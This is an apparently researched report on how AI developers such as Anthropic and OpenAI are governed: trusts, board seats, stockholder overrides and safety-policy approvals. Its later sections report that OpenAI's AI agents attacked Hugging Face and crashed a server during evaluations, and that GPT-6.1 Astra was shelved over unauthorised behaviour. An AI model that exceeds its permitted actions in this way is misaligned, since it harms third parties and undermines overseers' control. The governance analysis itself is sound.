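The independent directors suffered a setback on 21 August, when a federal judge dismissed major portions of the lawsuit against Unilever, although some of it survived (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Ten days later, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reported the appointment of three new independent directors with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech.

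By October the board had five members, and the founders were exploring a deal to separate the brand from Magnum and give employees a stake. According to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*, Magnum would have to approve the deal and says Ben & Jerry's isn't for sale.

People disagree about whether the mission has suffered. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, Cohen accuses the brand of shying away from criticizing the Trump administration. A company spokesperson responds by listing recent campaigns, including "Fudge Fascism". So the brand is still political, but its owner has had much more influence over who speaks for it.

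An AI developer's mission body could have the same problem if its powers depended on a contract with an owner that controlled everything else. Anthropic's Trust is better placed because its right to elect directors is in the charter, and the directors it elects share responsibility for the whole business, including the choice of chief executive. Also, no single stockholder owns most of Anthropic, whereas Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's.

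### Combining them, and the risk of deadlock

A board majority and a list of vetoes compensate fairly well for each other's weaknesses. A majority can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, and a veto still works if the directors are slow, misinformed or too loyal to management. OpenAI's Foundation has both powers, at least formally.

Every extra consent also makes it harder to get anything done. Suppose each body that must approve a plan approves 90% of good plans, independently of the others. With two bodies, 81% of good plans go ahead, and with five only 59% do. But extra consents also stop more dangerous releases. If each body independently catches half of them, two catch 75% and five catch about 97%. Real bodies catch fewer than that because they aren't independent. They often rely on the same reports from the same executives, so they make the same mistakes.

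Deadlock leaves things as they are, which is safe only if what the company is already doing is safe. If two bodies can't agree, a new model stays in the laboratory, but a model that people are already using to break into computer networks also stays on sale. A sensible list of vetoes would therefore require several consents to release a powerful model or transfer its weights, but let one body suspend a model. Hospitals or security teams may depend on the model by then, so the suspension should probably expire after a few weeks unless the board confirms it.

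Companies can also let directors bypass a veto. The Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* concerns a company whose early owners had to approve some of its actions in advance. After a stockholder objected, the company and the majority holder among those owners agreed on an exception. The company could act without the early owners' consent if its independent directors decided, unanimously and in good faith, that the action was in the best interest of the company and its stockholders.

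A mission body could accept a similar exception if it had elected at least one of the independent directors, because that director could prevent a unanimous vote. But the wording would need to change, because a test based only on the interests of the company and its stockholders would leave out the people the veto was meant to protect.

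## How a seat allocation can be changed or overruled

The exception in the BRP case lets directors bypass a veto for a single decision. A company can make a permanent change by rewriting the charter that gives a mission body its seats, or by eliminating the stock that carries the right to fill them. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, so the security of the Trust's four seats depends on the rules for such changes.

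### Six routes

The table shows whose consent each route needs under Delaware's default rules.

| Route | Whose consent it needs | How a charter can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the charter | The board, then holders of most of the voting stock; a class whose special rights would suffer also votes separately | Require larger majorities |
| Convert or cancel the special stock | Whoever the terms of the stock name | Require the holder's own consent |
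| Enlarge the board | Whoever can change the bylaws, unless the charter sets the number of seats | Fix the number, or guarantee the class a majority of any board |
| Merge the company into another | The board, then holders of most of the voting stock | Give the class a vote on any merger that would end its rights |
| Move to another state | The board, then holders of most of the voting stock | Give the class a vote on the move |
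| Wait for an expiry clause to take effect | Nobody | Leave out the end date |

A merger can also remove a class's seats, because the class's separate vote on harmful amendments doesn't extend to mergers unless the charter provides for it. At Larkfield, the invented developer, the directors in seats 3, 4 and 5 could approve a merger with an empty company whose charter has no Class M stock. The common and preferred stockholders would then vote on the merger, but the trust wouldn't, because its Class M stock lets it vote only on its own directors. If they approved it, the business would carry on as before, but the trust would lose its two seats. Lawyers usually prevent this by giving the class a vote on changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

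Enlarging the board is a slower way to change who controls it. If a trust elects four of seven directors and the stockholders add two seats for themselves, the trust has four of nine and loses its majority. Anthropic seems to have prevented this. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the authorized board, so the Trust should get a fifth seat on a board of nine.

Anthropic's investors lost Yasmin Razavi's seat through conversion, which did not require a vote to remove her. According to the Reuters story on Founder LLC, the September draft of the prospectus said Class F and Class A stockholders would elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third director whom Anthropic had not yet named.

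### The override before the listing

Morley and colleagues described the stockholders' power over the Trust as a failsafe to protect the stockholders' interests against the trustees. Anthropic added that the majority needed to use this power would rise as the Trust gained seats. Neither gave a figure. AI Lab Watch objected that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the Trust, and that outsiders could not tell how easily without the figures.

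Under the charter that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024, stockholders could change the Trust's provisions only by a vote that met the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which they could reach in either of two ways. The requirements went up in November 2025, one year after the Final Phase-In Date.

| How stockholders could vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group by group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
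| All voting stock together | 75% | 85% |

Non-voting preferred stock counted in neither vote, so Google couldn't have used its large non-voting stake against the Trust. The Trust's own Class T stock didn't count in the combined vote either.

The 85% vote was only one of two options, and the other could succeed with far fewer votes. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 votes, the founders hold 300, Series A holders 100, other voting preferred holders 400 and everyone else 200. Under the earlier rules, a group-by-group vote could succeed with 403 votes (151 from the founders, 51 from Series A holders and 201 from other voting preferred holders). Under the stricter rules, it could succeed with 575 (225, 50 and 300). A combined vote would have needed 750 under the earlier rules and 850 under the stricter ones.

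On these invented numbers, the founders can effectively veto a change. From November 2025, a change fails by both routes if 151 of their 300 votes go against it, because the founders' group falls short of 75% and the combined vote can't reach 85%. Neither the investors nor the founders could overrule the Trust without the other's help.

Three-quarters of the board also had to approve. On a five-member board that means four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of those three would have had to support the change.

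AI Lab Watch found another clause that appeared to stop Anthropic from weakening the Trust's rights while Class T stock existed. This seemed to conflict with having a procedure for amending those rights, and AI Lab Watch said its own reading "seems crazy". The reading is less strange under Delaware law, because Section 242 already gives a class a separate vote on amendments that harm its special rights. The Transfer Approval Threshold was therefore probably needed in addition to the Trust's consent.

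The charter in force in October 2026 fits this reading. loops found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock required the Trust's agreement as well as large majorities of several classes.

### The Trust Agreement

If the charter contained no override, the one Anthropic had described was presumably in the Trust Agreement, as loops concluded. AI Lab Watch had suspected in 2024 that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust came from that agreement.

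The charter sets out what the Class T share can do, while the Trust Agreement determines who decides how to use it. Stockholders with the power to dissolve the Trust or replace its trustees could therefore change who votes the share without amending the charter. The share would still elect most of the board.

A paper covered by Fortune (2026) argues that Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's, but says that a supermajority of investors has a similar power to end Anthropic's arrangement. Fortune calls this power a "kill switch". A supermajority could mean 60% or 95%, and might or might not include the founders.

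AI Lab Watch also noted that the Trust might get little warning of a change in who held the votes. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power. A buyer could therefore assemble a controlling stake through several smaller purchases without triggering the rule. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a 2% threshold, though it wasn't sure how much that would burden the company.

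### Class E stock and the employees' vote

The 2024 threshold had to change when Anthropic listed, because it counted the votes of preferred stockholders and Anthropic no longer has any. According to Libnanews, the Class T stock now has its own conditions for amendment, separate from the general vote that the founders control.

Employees may have a part in those conditions. Anthropic issues Class E stock to employees other than its co-founders. The stock has no economic rights, and the cover of the registration statement says it votes "only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as "specified protections". An earlier Reuters article, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, relayed a report that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

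Mowshowitz draws a much stronger conclusion from the registration statement. He thinks the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He read the filing closely, so the claim deserves some weight, but it can't follow from the founders' 50.1% of the general vote, because the Trust's four seats aren't part of that vote. The founders could win every general vote and still be unable to remove Reed Hastings, who holds one of those seats.

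They couldn't overrule the Trust through an ordinary charter amendment either. In Delaware the board has to propose an amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and on a full board the Trust's four directors could refuse. Even if the board proposed one, the Trust would have a separate class vote. Mowshowitz can be right only if the terms of the Class T stock or the Trust Agreement include a special procedure that doesn't require the Trust's consent and in which the Class E votes count.

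The employees' reported tie-breaking role would fit such a procedure. If the founders wanted to change the Trust's powers and the trustees refused, the employees would decide. The employees could also side with the Trust against the founders. Under this rule, each of the three groups would have a third of the power on the Banzhaf index.

"Specified protections" suggests instead that a change may need the consent of the founders, the employees and the Trust. If so, the employees can only block changes, and Class E stock makes the Trust safer. The tie-breaking description dates from September, before Anthropic filed publicly, so it may not match the final rules. Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, and it fits Anthropic's long-standing statement that an override exists. But the founders' and employees' power to use the override, and the number of employees who would have to agree, depend on the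 exact list of Class E matters.

### The founders' votes, counted

The founders have about 61.3% of the general vote, with 50.1% coming from the Class F share and 11.2% from their Class A stock. Financial Express reports their Class A holdings at the end of September, including some stock options, from the amended prospectus. They then sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, which left them with about 22.4% of the Class A stock. Their share of the vote is slightly lower if some of the options are still unexercised.

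This is enough for any question that needs a simple majority. The next table shows how much outside support the founders would need if Anthropic had applied its old percentages to the new stock, assuming every share votes.

| Hypothetical rule for changing the Trust | The founders' share of the vote | Share of all other votes they would need |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the general vote | 61.3% | 35% |
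| 85% of the general vote | 61.3% | 61% |
| 75% of Class A stock alone | 22.4% | 68% |
| 85% of Class A stock alone | 22.4% | 81% |

Excluding the founders' special share from the vote makes more difference than raising the required percentage. The founders would find it harder to win 75% of Class A stock alone than 85% of the general vote. It is therefore hard to judge a threshold such as 85% without knowing which stock is counted.

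The founders' voting total will also change as other holders' stock changes. At $83 a share, the fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion implies roughly 18 billion shares, many of which don't vote now. If all of them became Class A stock, the founders' own shares would add only about 4.6 percentage points, and their total would fall to 54.7%.

### If either special share disappears

Anthropic has planned for losing the Class F share, the Class T share or both. It said in its filing that the aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

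| Shares that remain | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|
| Class T and Class F | The Trust elects a majority; the founders' vote decides the rest |
| Class T only | The Trust elects a majority; Class A holders elect the rest |
| Class F only | The founders' vote would probably decide every seat |
| Neither | Class A holders would probably elect everyone |

The Class F share is the more likely of the two to disappear, because it begins to lapse once fewer than three eligible members remain in Founder LLC. Once it is gone, no stockholder would automatically outvote the rest in the general vote, and any override that relied on the founders would stop working without a new rule. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. This slightly overstates the Trust's control, because its directors would still have to agree with each other and the executives would still do the daily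 work.

At that point the board also splits into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. Seven directors would divide into groups of two, two and three. If each group contained one of the three seats that Class A holders elect, a hostile investor who won every election would take three years to fill all three, and those directors would still be outnumbered by the Trust's four.

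The three-group board would matter much more if the Class T share were also gone. An investor with most of the Class A votes could then take a majority of the board, but only after winning at two annual meetings. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, this structure was once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect all their directors every year, which makes them more responsive to stockholders. Anthropic has chosen to use the slower method once its founders can no longer block a buyer.

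The case where only the Class F share remains is the most worrying for the mission. Under Delaware's default rule, seats that no longer belong to a special class go to the general vote, where the founders have a majority. If the charter follows that rule, the founders could benefit most from an override that may need their support, because ending the Trust would give them the whole board.

Losing the Class T share would be different from losing the trustees. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the share, that person would elect most of the board. The charter's public benefit provisions would still bind the directors, but a determined new holder could elect directors who put profit first while staying within the law.

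### OpenAI's route runs through public officials

OpenAI's investors are not known to have any vote that could end the Foundation's right to appoint the company's board. The Foundation itself must approve that change, after notifying the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which gives them a chance to object before it takes effect. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have a similar chance to object to a change there.

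But the Foundation's consent may be easier to get than the trustees' would be, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. That would leave the attorneys general as the main obstacle, and OpenAI could try to renegotiate with them. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement.

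OpenAI can't withdraw from California's part of that agreement on its own. But attorneys general change with elections, and a future one might care more about keeping a large employer in the state than about the Foundation's powers. OpenAI's stockholders can't overrule an attorney general by voting, nor can Anthropic's use their votes to have one change the Trust. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether one trusts elected officials or large stockholders more, and there is little experience with either.

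### Whether a trust should have an override

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue them. Without an override, a bad group of trustees could stay in power indefinitely. They might elect incompetent directors, or become loyal to a government or a competitor. A court could step in if they abandoned the Trust's purpose, but that purpose is broad enough to permit many mistakes.

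The Trust's design may also be wrong. Anthropic has called the Trust an experiment, and nobody has run one like it at a company of this size. If the rules caused constant deadlock, for example, trustees who sincerely believed in them might refuse to change them. Without an override, investors would also have been more reluctant to fund a company whose board they could never regain control of, so there might have been a weaker Trust or none.

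Stockholders will be most tempted to use an override when the Trust is doing its job. If its directors held back a model worth $50 billion in sales, every Class A holder would lose money and could easily describe the decision as an error. Even if stockholders never used the override, trustees who know it could remove their powers may avoid choosing directors who would provoke stockholders.

If a large enough majority of ordinary stock could end the Trust, an investor could also buy that majority, end the Trust, put in managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the share price had risen. One proposed remedy is to give each holder votes equal to the square root of their shares, so that large holders have fewer votes per share. A holder of 100 million shares would then have 10,000 votes instead of 100 million. But if that holder divided the shares equally among 100 separate companies,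 the companies would have 100,000 votes in total, so the rule would need a reliable way to identify the real owner.

Requiring the employees' consent is a better protection against a buyer, because they don't get Class E stock by paying for it. Many of them also understand the technology and joined because of the mission. But they aren't neutral, because those who own ordinary stock gain when the company releases a profitable model, and executives decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss. If employees lose their Class E votes when they leave, management can gradually change who votes.

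An override is easier to defend if it lets stockholders replace the trustees but not abolish the Trust. The new trustees would have the same purpose and right to elect directors, so stockholders could remove people who had made serious mistakes without taking the seats for themselves. A one-year waiting period would also help, because a dispute over one model would probably end before the vote took effect.

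Founders and employees who hold an override have good reason to use it against trustees who are hostile to management, but not against trustees who have become too friendly with it. However well the override is designed, the Trust would also need someone outside the company who could challenge overly friendly trustees, as an attorney general can challenge the directors of OpenAI's Foundation.

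## Which safety decisions the elected directors make

Stockholders would have the strongest reason to override Anthropic's Trust if the company's directors held back a valuable model, but directors rarely make that kind of decision. Executives approve new models at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Directors can intervene, but otherwise they mostly review the executives' decisions or hear about them.

Each company has a written safety policy that divides up the work. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards for models whose dangerous abilities reach a "High" or "Critical" level.

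| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Management: staff experts draft a report | Management: staff test the model, and an internal group recommends safeguards |
| Approve a release | Management's decision, plus the board's and the Trust's approval in one special case | Management's decision |
| Tell the directors | Notice to the board and the Trust after management approves a report | Briefing for the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee on major releases |
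| Stop a release | The board can, by majority vote | The committee can, and so can the company's board |
| Change the policy | The board's approval, in consultation with the Trust | Apparently management's decision; the committee's part is undisclosed |

### Anthropic's executives decide and then tell the board

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, what could go wrong and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that depend on it.

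The executives must then promptly send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the internal criticism. Sending the criticism makes it harder for management to hide a serious disagreement among the staff. But by then the executives have made the decision, so directors who object have to reverse it instead of withholding their consent.

The duty to notify the board applies to Risk Reports, not to individual releases. Suppose Anthropic publishes reports in January and June and releases a new model in March. It must publish a separate risk analysis in March only if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Otherwise, the policy doesn't require anyone to tell the board about the model's risks before June. Amodei could still mention them at a board meeting, and the other directors could ask about them.

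Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the board receives a summary of these reports every quarter. The company must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director.

The Trust gained some powers of its own in April 2026. The trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The board is only consulted on that choice, so the Trust has more authority here than the directors it elects. But a review can't stop a release. Reviewers have 30 days to comment on a report that the executives have already approved, and the model may be on sale before they finish.

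The policy also leaves management to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's threshold is also a doubling, but it is measured against the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. Whether Anthropic has crossed it is therefore a matter of judgement. Crossing it can make an outside review compulsory and, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, can oblige it to delay.

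### When the Trust has to agree

The executives also need both the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if they justify going ahead largely by "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. For example, if a new model would help criminals break into hospital networks, Anthropic might argue that releasing it would make little difference because two competitors already sell models that are just as dangerous. This rule dates from the February version of the policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

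In these cases the Trust has something close to a reserved veto, because the trustees could refuse to approve the report even if all seven directors supported it.

The veto has two weaknesses. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so an employee will probably decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role and whether the Trust gets a vote. The board can also remove the rule by changing the policy. It has to consult the Trust first but doesn't need its consent.

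On a full board, the Trust's four directors could block such a change. With one of their seats empty, as in October 2026, Amodei could have proposed removing the Trust's veto and used his tie-breaking vote to pass the proposal.

### OpenAI's committee hears before a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The company isn't supposed to release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development.

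OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and has a contractual right to block the company's actions on safety. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can delay a release until its concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). Its members can therefore object before the public gets the model, a chance that Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee its directors.

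The committee has used this power. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified that it had made two formal requests for delay, and that its frequent requests for more information before final review had also held up models. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. The committee's influence therefore seems to extend beyond the two formal requests. But if the executives always agreed, nobody has seen what would happen if they refused.

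Apart from Kolter, the committee's members in September 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom now sit on both boards. If they are still on the committee, shared directors probably make up most of it.

It is less clear who can change the framework. The company writes it and announces the updates, so management apparently decides. The committee's approval right may cover these changes, but OpenAI hasn't published the wording of the contract that creates the right. As of early September 2026, OpenAI hadn't updated the framework since April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain. The framework therefore didn't mention the committee's power to stop a release or the split between the Foundation and the company.

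The staff who carry out the framework have also changed. Goryachev, a blogger citing an August *Financial Times* report, wrote that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. Senior staff in several other teams now do that work. A committee of part-time directors relies heavily on those tests and may find it harder to question several teams than one.

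OpenAI has a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. However, Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise OpenAI only for failing to follow the newer, narrower one. The newer framework leaves out, for example, the promise to stop developing a model once it reaches the Critical level. If executives broke that promise, the directors and the Foundation's committee would be the main people able to hold them to it.

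### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

In October, KSL named two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The Trust fills both of their seats, so neither depends on the founders' votes to stay on the board.

The July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy refers only to the full board and gives this committee no role. The committee might review Risk Reports before the other directors do, or question the Responsible Scaling Officer, but Anthropic hasn't said that the committee can stop a release. A board can usually delegate some of its authority to a committee, so this one may have powers that the policy doesn't mention.

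The committee has only two members, so both normally have to agree before it can act. If Narasimhan wanted more testing and Liddell didn't, the committee couldn't make a recommendation, and Narasimhan would have to take his case to the whole board.

### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Directors had a formal vote on at least one major safety decision in 2026, the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. The rewrite dropped that pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

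Anthropic now promises to delay in much narrower circumstances. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar commitment for when all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. In other cases Anthropic may still pause, as an April update clarified, but it doesn't have to.

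Anthropic's reason was that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling new models. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the resulting policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

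The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic hasn't published how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. Semafor quotes an unnamed "board member" who preferred the flexible approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". If that person was a board member, at least one director defended the change in public.

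The Trust's directors probably couldn't have defeated the rewrite alone. Even after Liddell joined that month, they could only tie the vote, and Amodei could have broken the tie if the rule in the October charter already applied.

### Mythos Preview and the November delay

Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, its model with strong cybersecurity skills. The trustees could advise the company's leaders, but under the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had authority over the release. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the board discussed or voted on it.

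Management also seems to have made Anthropic's other big decision of the year. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend) and to protect its weights from theft.

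Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to pause pretraining for six weeks, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He didn't say whether "we" included the board. The policy didn't require the board to take part, because it lets executives pause development whenever they think it appropriate. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

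At the same time, Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). It paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

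All of this is consistent with what Amodei told investors on the day of the listing, when he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releases and not to bend to business pressure (Hindustan Times). But he made that promise as chief executive, and the board chooses his successor, who wouldn't be bound by it.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra was approaching the Critical level for cyber attacks, and it paused some training and testing. It had also recently discovered that its AI agents were behind a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and slow its training in the meantime. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run.

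The Preparedness Framework should have guided that decision, but it didn't set out which safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI had intended to add them to the framework before any model reached that level, so people at OpenAI had to decide during the crisis both what would be safe enough and whether the company had achieved it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the Foundation's committee approved the restart. It has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

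The next month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The Foundation's committee can block this kind of release, but the public doesn't know whether the committee blocked it, asked for a delay or only heard that the executives had already changed their minds.

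OpenAI announced another delay in November. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, Deutscher reports. Altman sits on both boards, so he could have raised the question with either. Neither board's part in the decision is public.

| Decision in 2026 | Who is known to have decided | The directors' part |
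|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rewrites its safety policy | Executives proposed it | The board had to approve; the vote is undisclosed |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic's management, under its policy | Undisclosed; trustees reportedly encouraged it |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Amodei and unnamed colleagues | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI pauses and restarts training | The company | Undisclosed |
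| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The company, after researchers raised concerns | Undisclosed |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Under the accord, each board would in effect give some of its members particular responsibility for AI safety.

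The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but a board could ignore it without breaking any law. However, a listed company that falsely claimed to follow it could face lawsuits from investors.

The request for a board committee probably changes little at Anthropic, which already has one. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company, so the company might need to create another or argue that the existing one is enough. xAI has the most to do, because its parent, SpaceX, planned no board safety committee for its listing, and Elon Musk could replace the members of any committee it created.

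In his November essay, Amodei asked for laws that go further than the accord. He wants companies to assess risks whenever they start developing a model or prepare to use one internally, and to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The government would also block the training or release of models whose safeguards hadn't kept up with their capabilities. These rules would apply to every developer, regardless of who elects its directors.

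### What a different division of seats might have changed

The rewrite of Anthropic's policy is the decision most likely to have gone differently, because it needed a board vote. If the Trust had already elected four directors and all four had opposed the change, they could have kept the old pledge to pause, but there is no sign that they would have. The Trust chose experienced business leaders, who may well have found Anthropic's argument about careless competitors convincing. A board elected by investors would probably have approved the rewrite too, since the new policy gave the company more freedom to release products. Directors with careers in AI safety might have rejected it, so the Trust's choice of directors may have mattered more than the number it elected.

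Kolter's two formal delays at OpenAI may well also have depended on who elects the directors. In an ordinary company whose investors elect the board, executives can usually release a product without asking anyone outside management. One or both delays might have happened anyway if staff had shared the committee's concerns. But the committee had the authority to insist on more time, and its reason for asking didn't depend on sales.

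Mythos Preview is a harder case. Directors chosen by investors might have pressed for a wider release, because excluding customers meant losing sales. But they would also have worried about lawsuits and bad publicity if criminals had used the model to attack a bank. Amodei would probably have limited the release under either board, and a board that disagreed would have had to overrule or replace him.

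OpenAI's August pause would probably have happened under almost any board, because the company had just admitted that its models had attacked another business, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. It is less clear that other boards would have restarted after ten days. Directors under pressure from investors might have wanted to restart sooner, while a more independent safety committee might have insisted on written safeguards first.

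Investors don't seem to have objected much to Anthropic's November delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed. Public stockholders couldn't have voted out the founders in any case. Investors will have more reason to object if Anthropic extends the delay and a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

It isn't clear that any division of board seats would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Staff made these decisions within days, and it isn't known whether anyone told the safety committee. Different directors could have helped only if they had already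 required staff to report such incidents to them, or to stop testing until someone more senior approved a restart.

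## When a majority of seats is not enough

Directors who learn of a problem in time and have the votes to act on it can still fail. On Friday 17 November 2023, a majority of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday, the directors had agreed to take him back, although nobody had outvoted them or changed the rules on who could vote.

### Four votes out of six

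The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) all worked for OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner (an AI governance researcher at Georgetown University) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). Sutskever and the independent directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove him and Brockman from the board. Investors, including Microsoft, had no vote.

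With six directors, a motion needed four votes if everyone attended, so any one of the four who voted to remove Altman could have saved his job. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He waited until it was feasible, after several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

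At the three independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of turning executives against each other. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he knew about them. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people they described, and he testified that it hadn't occurred to him.

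### The reversal

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned in protest. Murati became interim chief executive and then moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). The directors replaced her with a second interim chief executive, but that didn't calm the staff either.

Microsoft announced on the Monday that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and employees threatened in a letter to follow them. More than 95% of employees asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation, according to a statement by Bret Taylor, the board's next chair, in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Sutskever also signed the letter, and testified in 2026 that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and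 trustworthy businessperson’*.

The independent directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind, because they were three of the four directors who remained after Friday's vote. They could lawfully have refused to bring Altman back, but they negotiated the settlement that installed a new board, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

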